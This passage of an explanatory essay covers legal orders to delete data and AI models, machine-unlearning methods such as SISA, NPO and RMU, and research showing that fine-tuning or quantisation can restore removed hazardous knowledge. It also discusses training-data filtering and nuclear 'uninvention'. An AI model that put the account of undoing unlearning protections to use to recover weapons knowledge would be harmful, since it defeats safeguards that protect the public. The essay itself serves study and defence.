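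Deleting only the data would leave the company with most of what it had gained by breaking the law. If it can keep the model, it has little reason to obey next time, because it needs the photographs only once. On the other hand, the penalty may bear no relation to the offence. A company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model on data of which a tiny fraction was unlawful, and deleting the whole model would also harm customers who had done nothing wrong. The FTC's best-known orders concern specialised systems that one company ran for its own purposes, so they have not really tested the remedy on a large general-purpose model. (The next section considers whether a developer can remove the influence of particular data and keep the rest.)

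Such an order is most likely to work when the model has never left the company's servers. Everalbum knew where its models were, and its managers risked prosecution if they lied, although the sworn statement did not prove that the models had been deleted. An order against Microsoft over MS-Celeb-1M could not have deleted the 20 model collections that strangers had put on GitHub. The FTC would have had to find those people, many of them probably outside the United States, and show that each had broken the law.

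### The Bartz settlement

The AI company Anthropic agreed to a destruction clause when it settled a lawsuit over pirated books. It had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from the online collections Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued. In June 2025, the judge ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, which copyright law allows, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

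The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the two collections, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment, unless another legal duty obliges it to keep them longer. Anthropic itself certifies the destruction and no outside inspector searches its storage, so the authors, like Alice in the earlier example, must rely on a statement from the party that held the files. Anthropic has less reason to cheat than most holders of a banned file would. It has a great deal to lose from a false statement, which employees, later lawsuits or leaked documents could expose, and it can now buy the books legally and cheaply.

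The clause does not require Anthropic to delete its models, and it does not affect the two pirate collections, which thousands of other people have copied. The authors received compensation and Anthropic's promise to give up its own library, but their books still circulate in those copies.

### When a court forbids deletion

Courts often forbid companies to delete files that may be evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied its articles to train ChatGPT. The newspaper wanted to search users' conversations for places where ChatGPT had reproduced its work. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. In May 2025, a judge ordered the company to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, including logs of conversations that users had asked it to erase.

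OpenAI objected that the order overrode its promises to its users, few of whom had anything to do with the lawsuit. The newspaper's side replied, reasonably, that people who had used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be the most likely to delete the evidence. The order did not cover business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, or customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored none of their data. Those agreements protected customers better than a right to deletion could have, because OpenAI had nothing to preserve.

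An order like this can also conflict with the GDPR. Article 17 lets an organisation refuse erasure when European or national law obliges it to keep the data, but an American court order does not count as either. The separate exception for legal claims might apply, but a company that kept data to avoid punishment by an American court could still have to justify that decision to a European regulator.

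OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already set aside. A conversation that a user deleted that June would have disappeared from her account as usual, but OpenAI had to keep a copy. Under the Bartz settlement, Anthropic must likewise keep the pirated books if another court needs them as evidence, until that case is over, even though the authors want them destroyed.

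## Can an artefact's content be removed from a model trained on it?

When Everalbum destroyed its face-recognition models on the FTC's orders, it also lost whatever they had learned from lawful photographs. A developer in that position would rather remove only the influence of the unlawful data. *Machine unlearning* is meant to do this by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Researchers also hope to use it to remove dangerous knowledge from language models.

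### Why there is no file to delete

Most derivatives of an artefact have identifiable parts. If a student appears in DukeMTMC-ReID, anyone with a copy can look through the cropped pictures and delete the ones of her. But a language model trained on her blog consists of billions of weights, and no particular group of them stores the blog.

During training, a program gives the model a small batch of examples, measures how wrong its predictions are, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error:

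*w*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*) − *η* × (average gradient over the batch).

Here *w*(*t*) stands for the weights at step *t*, the gradient measures how the error changes as each weight changes, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. By the end of training, the blog and every other document have influenced the same weights.

Subtracting the training steps that used the blog would not undo its influence. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that each later step starts from weights the blog has already changed, so the blog also affects steps that never used it. Batches also come in random order, so two training runs on the same data normally end with different weights, and there is no single "model without the blog" to work back to.

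Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, conclude that nobody can cleanly find and delete one training example in a model's weights the way they could delete a database entry. A developer can instead delete the example from the training data and train a new model. For a large model, this may cost as much as training the original, which is why much of the research on unlearning is about cheaper methods.

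### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning is *exact* if the model it produces has the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch, by the same procedure, on the training data without the part the developer wants to remove. The definition compares distributions because training is random. Two models trained on the same data may have different weights, so comparing one pair of models would not show whether unlearning was exact.

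*Approximate* unlearning aims only to come close. In its most careful form, for any set *S* of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model is in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[retrained model is in *S*] + *δ*,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is zero, no outcome is more than about 11 per cent likelier after unlearning than after retraining. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

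Bogen and her co-authors note that researchers have proved guarantees of this kind almost entirely for models that sort things into categories, and that the methods do not carry over easily to models that generate text or pictures. For a large language model, "approximate unlearning" usually means that a developer has adjusted the weights and then tested whether the model still gives the unwanted answers, which is a much weaker claim than a proved guarantee.

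### Splitting the data in advance

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, devised by Bourtoule and his co-authors, reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning by limiting how far each record's influence spreads. The developer divides the data into *shards*, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

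Suppose a company has a million records in 20 shards of 50,000. To remove one record, it retrains on 49,999 records instead of 999,999, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. It can save more by dividing each shard into *slices*, adding them to the training one at a time and storing the weights before each addition. If the record is in the 40th of 50 slices, the company goes back to the weights it stored before that slice and continues training from there without the record. This saves little when the record is in an early slice, so with 50 slices the average computation falls by only about a third. Together, sharding and slicing reduce the computation to about a thirtieth of full retraining.

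The advantage shrinks when requests arrive together, because they land in different shards. If a company with *S* shards handles *K* requests in one batch, it can expect to retrain on roughly 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K* of its data:

| Requests in the batch | Share of the data to retrain on, with 20 shards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Sixty deletion requests out of a million records are enough to use up nearly all the saving from sharding. Requests may be rarer in practice. Bourtoule et al. cite evidence from Google's handling of the right to be forgotten that suggests a rate of around one per million records.

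The measured speedups were smaller than the best case. With 20 shards and 50 slices, removing eight records from a model of shopping habits was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and removing 18 from a model that reads house numbers was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points for both. On ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures in 1,000 categories, removing 39 records was only 1.36 times faster. The share of pictures for which the model's five best guesses included the right label also fell by 19 percentage points, because each shard contained too few examples of each category.

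Starting from a model already trained on public pictures reduced the loss of accuracy considerably. In one test with ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. But the method then makes removal easier only for data that the company added, so it doesn't help anyone who wants their picture removed from the public data.

SISA is poorly suited to large language models. The developer has to choose it before training, and Bogen and her co-authors give Llama 3 405B as an example of a finished model that nobody can convert. Twenty small models may write worse than one large one, and it is harder to combine their outputs by majority vote when each output is a paragraph instead of a label. SISA also requires the developer to know which records to remove. If a dangerous fact appears on 100 web pages, it is probably in all 20 shards, and the developer would have to find every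 page and retrain all 20 models.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that even the exact guarantee covers only people who choose what to delete without reference to the models already published. It does not cover someone who asks for deletion because the model has just revealed her address. The paper proposes a version with independently chosen shards that covers such requests too.

### Pushing a model away from an answer

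Most methods for language models adjust the finished weights instead of retraining. The developer collects a *forget set*, which contains examples of what the model should no longer produce, and a *retain set*, which contains ordinary material it should still handle well.

*Gradient ascent* runs training backwards on the forget set. Normal training reduces the loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the right text, and gradient ascent increases it. Since this alone would damage everything else, developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set. The combined method, called gradient difference, minimises

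*L*(*θ*) = −*L*_forget(*θ*) + *α* *L*_retain(*θ*),

where *θ* stands for the weights and *α* sets how much the retain set counts.

The first term has no lower bound because it depends on the logarithm of a probability. Cutting the probability of a forbidden sentence from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand. The method therefore keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped producing the sentence, and eventually the model may stop producing sensible text at all.

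*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), or NPO, adapts a technique for training models on people's preferences. The ordinary technique uses pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected ones, and minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/*β*) log(1 + *r*^*β*), where *r* = π_*θ*(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*).

The ratio *r* is the current model's probability of giving the unwanted answer *y* to prompt *x*, divided by the original model's probability of giving it. The expression can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound with preventing the collapse.

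Differentiating the expression shows that NPO's update for each example is the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2*r*^*β*/(1 + *r*^*β*). At the start *r* is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods are the same. With *β* = 1, once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the updates have almost stopped. As *β* approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1, and *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that NPO then becomes gradient ascent. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes NPO, which is still in use, as a stabilised form of gradient ascent.

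Both formulas reduce the probability of certain answers. Any change to the weights that does this satisfies them, because neither has a term for what the weights contain.

### Scrambling the inside, and a test of hazardous knowledge

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with a test of hazardous knowledge. It minimises

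*L*(*θ*) = average over the forget set of ‖*h*_*θ*(*x*) − *v*‖² + *α* × average over the retain set of ‖*h*_*θ*(*x*) − *h*_0(*x*)‖²,

where *h*_*θ*(*x*) is the adjusted model's activations at a chosen layer, *h*_0(*x*) is the original model's, and *v* is a random direction. The first term makes hazardous text produce meaningless activations, which leaves the later layers with little to work on. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text close to what they were.

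Hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap, so pushing a model's activations in a random direction can damage both. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all features of the activations and proposes disturbing only selected ones.

The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are proxies that ask for knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need but are not dangerous to publish. Each has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25 per cent.

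In practice, a model that knows nothing can do much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the choices together and so cannot compare them. A high score on the original test may overstate what a model knows, and a small drop after unlearning may mean only that the model has become worse at guessing.

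### Hidden or removed?

A model can fail such a test because the knowledge is gone or because something stops the model from using it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to distinguish these two cases.

They start from a strict definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has really removed this fact, the weights afterwards should be no different, apart from chance, from what they would have been had the true answer been 1949. In the language of information theory, the mutual information between the weights and the answer should be zero:

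*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *U*(*θ*) is the model after unlearning and *Y* is the correct answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They took facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the others. Retraining could not have taught the model the facts it was tested on, so if it answered those correctly again, the answers must have been in the weights all along.

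Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers), mostly on a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning did not help much. With one setting, RMU cut the model's accuracy on ordinary questions to 25 per cent, yet the model could still recover most of the years it was supposed to have forgotten.

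The exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught the model shortly before unlearning them. After gradient difference or training on false answers, the model recovered less than 35 per cent of its accuracy on these. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31 per cent after similar retraining, so there was little left to recover. Recently added facts may be stored superficially enough for unlearning to remove them. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts they have just added, so their experiments may overstate how well it works on facts learned earlier.

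The experiment can't prove that the knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different way, retraining the model on some facts might not bring back the rest, even though they were all still there. A failed attempt to recover the facts is stronger evidence that they are gone if the attempt was thorough.

Knowledge can also return without anyone trying to recover it. Developers often *quantise* a model, storing each weight with fewer bits to save space. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that unlearned models tended to regain forgotten content when stored at four bits per weight, but behaved much like the full versions at eight. Rounding explains the difference. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, and the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. A finer format can preserve the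 change. Unlearning methods designed to avoid damaging the rest of the model tend to make small changes, which rounding is most likely to erase.

These two results date from 2024, and researchers have since developed methods to address them. But in August 2025, O'Brien and his co-authors reported that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, still consistently undid the existing protections. Even harmless training undid some of them. *Circuit breaking*, a relative of RMU and among the most resistant methods available, quickly stopped working when the team trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A hospital that adapted such a model to its own paperwork could remove the protection without knowing it was there.

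### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

The best evidence that developers can do better comes from *distillation*, in which a new "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first used it to show why methods that adjust outputs fail.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on English only. The oracle represents what perfect unlearning of Korean ought to produce. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs on both English and Korean text, so the bilingual model behaved as if it had unlearned Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which started from random weights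 and was trained to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

The two students behaved alike at the end of their training, so the difference must have been in their weights. Only one had started with weights that already encoded Korean. The team saw the same pattern when it tried to remove multiplication and division from models that had learned arithmetic. Matching the outputs of a model that never saw the data therefore doesn't show that the content has been removed.

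Unlearning can leave a skill hidden in a model, but a new model trained on that model's outputs does not inherit it. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods, including gradient difference and RMU, to a teacher model and then trained a fresh student on its outputs. The students relearned the unwanted skill far more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data from the start. Results were worse when the teacher had unlearned badly. After RMU, the arithmetic teacher still got 6.8 per cent of the forbidden problems right and only 62 per cent of the permitted ones, and its student was less resistant to relearning than the others.

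Training a fresh student costs a great deal, so the team also tried a compromise that damages the teacher and then repairs it. The student starts from

*θ*_start = (1 − *α*) *θ*_suppressed + *αβN*,

where *θ*_suppressed is the unlearned model, *N* is random noise, *β* sets the strength of the noise, and *α* sets how much of the old model to replace (neither is the *α* or *β* of the earlier formulas). If *α* is zero, nothing changes. If *α* and *β* are both 1, the student starts from scratch. At its strongest, this method resisted relearning as well as full retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing cost. It also needed labels on only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering requires somebody or something to judge every document.

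Lee and colleagues report that the method also makes unlearning more durable on WMDP. But their main experiments used models of about 100 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models, and removed a language that made up half the training data. Dangerous biology is a tiny part of a large model's training data and has no clear boundary. The result is still encouraging, because many companies already distil their large models into ones that are cheaper to run, and could add an unlearning step first. They would also have to delete the teacher, which would still contain the dangerous content.

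### Leaving the data out

O'Brien and his co-authors tried to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of models from the beginning. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without the documents most relevant to such weapons.

The researchers filtered the training data in two stages because reading hundreds of millions of documents carefully would take too long. A program first searched for terms on a blocklist, which another model had compiled from about 24,000 specialised papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in, which cleared about 92 per cent of the main training data with very little computation. A small language model then read the rest and judged which documents were really about the topic. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

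The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document that the blocklist caught, about one in twelve, though much of this material was harmless. The resulting models still did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense, and school and college biology. The comparison left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the removed material, so it does not show how much less useful the models would be to a virologist.

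On the hazardous questions asked without visible answer choices, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. More importantly, they resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of specialised text. The best methods applied after training withstood less than a tenth as much. Ordinary further training on encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, because the models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

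The team doubts that 10,000 training steps is a lot in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run 100 can run several thousand more for little extra money. Good training material may be the greater obstacle. The WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect than a harmless proxy. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured how much dangerous material someone would need.

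Filtering also offers little protection when the relevant passage is in the prompt. A filtered model can still understand scientific text, so it can read the passage and answer questions about it almost as well as any other model. Adding circuit breaking helped because it made the model handle such passages badly, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text. How much this matters depends on what text is available. Someone who already has the passage could read it without a model, though a model might explain it.

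The same weakness can be an advantage on a service that the developer controls. The developer could train one model on filtered data for everybody and give it access to a library of sensitive papers only when the user is a vetted researcher. A vetted virologist would get useful answers, but the model could not draw on the papers when answering unvetted users.

O'Brien and his co-authors also tried replacing the missing documents with false ones, hoping this would make it harder to train the models on the correct information later than simply leaving the documents out. This didn't work, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because they taught the subject's style and vocabulary.

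Filtering also works better for some kinds of content than others. Other researchers have filtered out toxic language and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and his co-authors suspect that this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can learn general tendencies such as rudeness from anywhere in its training data. If they are right, filtering should work much better for a recipe than for an attitude. Their models were small by current standards and their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain how well the results would hold for a much larger model that can infer information missing from its training data.

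### Removing data is different from suppressing outputs

People who ask for unlearning often want either to have their data taken out of the model or to stop the model from producing something. Bogen and her co-authors call these goals *removal* and *suppression*, and argue that achieving one does not ensure the other.

Suppression leaves the data's influence in the model's weights, as the recovery experiments confirm. If a law or court order requires a company to remove someone's photographs from a model, the company can't comply just by making the model refuse to draw that person.

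Removing content from a model's training data does not control what the model can produce. A developer might delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man and retrain the model from scratch. The model could still draw him if it had seen photographs of children in Spider-Man costumes, or if a user described him well enough. Bogen and her co-authors point to CommonCanvas, an image generator whose makers left out unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. When a user asks for Mickey Mouse, it can still use what it learned from personal photographs in which he appears. To prevent this, a developer would have to decide what else counts as Spider-Man or Mickey Mouse, and a broad rule, such as deleting everything red and blue with a spider on it, would remove far too much.

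This objection also applies to exact unlearning, which guarantees that the model is no different from one trained without *U*. If the developer has put the wrong things in *U*, the guarantee still holds but the result is wrong. It is clear what belongs in *U* when a person wants her medical record removed, but nobody can confidently list what belongs there when the target is "how to make a dangerous virus".

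Filtering a model's answers is often a more practical way to suppress content than removing it from the model. But a filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, so the service still includes a system that has learned what he looks like, even if the model has lost that information.

Bogen and her co-authors doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance, and want judges and regulators to ask for reasonable efforts instead. That seems right for copyright, where one picture that slips through does limited harm. It is less reassuring for weapons, because a method that blocks 99 answers in 100 may satisfy a court, but a determined user could still get a dangerous answer by asking repeatedly.

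### Can an outsider check?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no one can confirm from a model's weights alone that a record has been removed from it. For example, if a hospital told a patient that it had removed her record from a diagnostic model, an expert could not verify the claim just by examining the weights.

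Each training step depends only on the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have the same average. In a toy model with one weight, two records with gradients of 2 and 4 move the weight as far as two records with gradients of 1 and 5. If a hospital trained the model on the first pair, which included a patient's record, it could say that it had used the second, and the final model would be identical. The same weights can therefore result from training with or without her record, and nothing in them shows which happened.

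A log of the whole training run does not prove that the model was trained without the patient's record. The hospital could leave the model unchanged and edit the log, replacing every batch that contained the record with another batch that has almost the same average. An auditor who repeated the steps would find small discrepancies, but she has to tolerate some anyway, because different computers round their calculations differently. Thudi and his co-authors call this substitution *forging*, and managed it with standard models and datasets.

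"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is well defined only as a property of a procedure. An auditor can check whether a company ran an algorithm known to remove a record's influence, but can't tell from the finished weights whether the model has unlearned the record. This undermines methods that claim success because their weights look like those of a retrained model. A company that really retrains without the record still removes its influence, even if it can't prove this with the weights.

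*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on comparison with a retrained model generally can't be audited, because the auditor doesn't have the retrained model. It proposes a statistical test of whether the model's outputs are independent of the information that was meant to be removed. This is easier to check and may be enough for privacy or fairness, but it would not be enough for dangerous knowledge, since Lee and colleagues' bilingual model had the right outputs but still relearned Korean quickly.

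Researchers are studying how to audit the procedure, including in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). Thudi and his co-authors favour *verifiable computation*, in which a computer produces a cryptographic proof that it ran a given program on given data. Such a proof could show that a company had trained a new model without the patient's record, but not that the company had deleted the old one, for the same reason that Bob could not prove to Alice that he had no second drive.

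For dangerous knowledge, an outsider cares more about what somebody could get out of the model than about which documents the developer trained it on. Testers can disprove a developer's claim to have removed the knowledge by recovering it from the model. If they can't recover it, they have shown only that those particular attempts failed.

### One developer's model and everybody else's copies

A developer with the only copy of a model can train a replacement on filtered data or distil one from a teacher model that has been through unlearning. The developer can then delete the old weights, including checkpoints saved during training. With SISA, the developer must also delete the weights stored after training on the slice of data that contains the record.

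Imperfect unlearning is more useful while the developer holds the only copy of the model, because users can't retrain or compress weights they don't have. The developer can also watch for users who repeatedly try to bypass it. This protection weakens if the developer lets customers adapt the model to their own data, since ordinary further training may restore the removed knowledge.

None of this affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Even users who switch to an unlearned version can retrain its weights, so some of them will be able to recover any content that it only hides.

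Filtering the training data is the better choice for open weights because it affects every copy of the model. But the developer has to do it before the first release, and a subject that looks harmless then may later prove dangerous. By that time, every downloaded copy will already contain what the model learned about it.

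## Can dangerous knowledge be rebuilt after the copies are gone, and can it be contained?

Suppose a developer deletes a dangerous model along with every checkpoint and backup, and nobody else ever had a copy. People may still be able to rebuild it, because its makers remember how they built it and anyone who heard about it knows that it worked.

### What people still know

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an *information hazard* as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a skilled person to work out the details. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out which of many known ideas is especially dangerous.

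Deleting every copy of a file removes the data hazard but leaves the idea, including the knowledge that the thing is possible. That knowledge can determine whether anyone tries to build it again. Suppose a criminal group would gain $50 million from a model like the deleted one, and trying to build it would cost $10 million. If the group thinks it has a one in ten chance of success, the expected gain is only $5 million and the attempt isn't worth making. If it then learns that somebody else has succeeded, it might raise its estimate to six in ten, which would increase the expected gain to $30 million.

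Other countries pursued nuclear weapons partly because they had learned that the weapons could be built. MacKenzie describes in *Knowing Machines* how the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top-priority programme in 1945, after the American bombs had shown that the task was feasible. Britain's test in 1952 suggested to France that a bomb was easier to build than it had assumed. These governments also had military reasons to want one.

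A campaign to erase something can create an attention hazard. People who want to do harm have countless methods to choose from, and Bostrom points out that they may take an attempt to hide one as a sign of its value. In Asimov's Foundation novels, Trevize likewise takes the missing records of Earth as a sign that Earth is important.

### Could people uninvent the atomic bomb?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that people could at least partly uninvent nuclear weapons, which most writers on the subject assume is impossible.

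Their argument depends on *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people can't fully put into words and so can't pass on through documents alone. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from written instructions, for example. Physics textbooks would survive nuclear disarmament, but the designers' skills would last only as long as designers practised them and trained successors. If all design work stopped for about two generations, the people with these skills would be dead. Anyone who then wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original invention, even with the old documents.

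When physicists planned the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, they already understood the basic science of the atomic bomb, but that knowledge was clearly not enough to build one. In 1942 the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought about six theorists could solve the bomb's theoretical problems, and the first plan had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

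MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer models with up to a million lines of code, but said they still needed human judgement. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual power of an explosion came within 25 per cent of it. Dennis adds in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War.

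Copying the American atomic bomb took the Soviet Union and Britain years. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recount that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the design in June 1945. The Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain's also took longer, although several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

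These delays are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries also had to build a nuclear industry, and the Soviet Union had to do so after a devastating war. A case within the United States avoids this problem. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed, one of them leaving the tower that held the device still standing. But the Livermore team was trying new designs, as Dennis acknowledges, and might have done better by copying an old one.

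MacKenzie describes how Iraq's well-funded nuclear weapons programme, which began in the mid-1970s, searched the published literature thoroughly and bought much of its equipment from Western companies. It had still not produced a bomb by 1991, and a shortage of skilled people was one of its main weaknesses. An Israeli air raid had also put its reactor out of action in 1981. Skill probably mattered in all these cases, but none of them shows how much of the delay came from a lack of it.

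### Objections to uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi raise several objections to their own argument. Everyone now knows that the bomb is possible, so people starting a new programme would be more confident than those who started the first. They could also learn some of the skills in civilian nuclear power or other industries. And every well-documented programme since 1945 has aimed at a sophisticated arsenal, so somebody who wanted only a crude device might need much less skill. Experts disagreed sharply about how hard a crude device would be to build. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, warned for years that a small group with the right material could do it. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, dismissed the idea. Taylor later put his name to an assessment that gave more weight to the skills such a group would need.

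Another difficulty is that manufacturers gradually build skill into equipment. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first it required a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine and train people to use it. So while weapons designers were losing their skills over two generations, companies with no interest in weapons might be making some of those skills unnecessary.

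Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but will probably make it slower and more expensive, with more early failures. The delay could still be valuable because it gives intelligence agencies more time to discover a secret programme. If they had a 30 per cent chance of doing so each year, they would discover 30 per cent of programmes that take one year and 76 per cent of those that take four. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the institutions and changing how people think about the weapons.

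This argument is much less reassuring for digital artefacts, because a lack of tacit knowledge makes it hard to rebuild something but hardly hinders using a copy. Someone with an old bomb design still has to build the bomb, whereas someone with the weights of an AI model can run it with ordinary software, as people did on laptops within days of the LLaMA leak. A company whose engineers had all left might well struggle to train the same model again, but this would protect the public only if every copy were gone.

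### Assembling a secret from public sources

In 1979, the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources. The government sued to stop publication under a law that restricts information about nuclear weapons no matter who produces it.

Judge Warren (1979) sided with the government that March in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information. Warren was not convinced that all of it was public, and he thought putting it together took skill even if it was, because the writer had to recognise what was relevant and guess correctly. Twenty-six years after the first American hydrogen bomb, only five countries had one.

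Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the weapon requires a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He reasoned that a delay could matter even if other countries were going to succeed eventually. He also thought a wrongful ban would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected later, whereas a nuclear war caused by publication could not.

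The ban lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a letter identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers published it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government then gave up, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November 1979.

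MacKenzie judges that the lawsuit backfired, because it drew attention to Morland's article and in effect confirmed some of his guesses. It also turned the search for such information into a cause. On the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, a student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report that officials had declassified by mistake.

Warren's point about assembly is still a good one. If the physicists were right, the pieces had been public for some time, yet few outsiders had put them together. Deleting Morland's article would not have made the knowledge irrecoverable, because another writer could have used the same sources. Deleting the sources would have meant removing library material that was mostly harmless on its own, and the choice of what to remove would have revealed the secret to a careful observer.

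### Can a language model put the pieces together?

A developer who filters dangerous documents out of a model's training data faces the same difficulty, because hints may remain in documents that look harmless. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether language models could use such hints.

In their best-known experiment, they further trained a model on statements that each gave the distance between a known city and one called only "City 50337". Distances from three known cities are usually enough to locate another, but the model saw each distance in a separate training example. It could still identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, such as which country it was in, when the questions included no distances and it wasn't allowed to reason step by step.

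The team designed five tasks of this kind. In one, a model shown only the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. In another, a model shown only pairs of inputs and outputs could describe the mathematical function connecting them. GPT-4 generally did better than the older GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated structures.

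Later studies made the result look narrower. Balesni, Korbak and Evans reported in 2024 that models trained on two invented facts in separate documents failed to combine them when they had to answer immediately, but could if they wrote out their reasoning. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found a simple explanation for many experiments of this type. The extra training had mostly added one constant push towards a general concept, rather than making the models reason through the clues.

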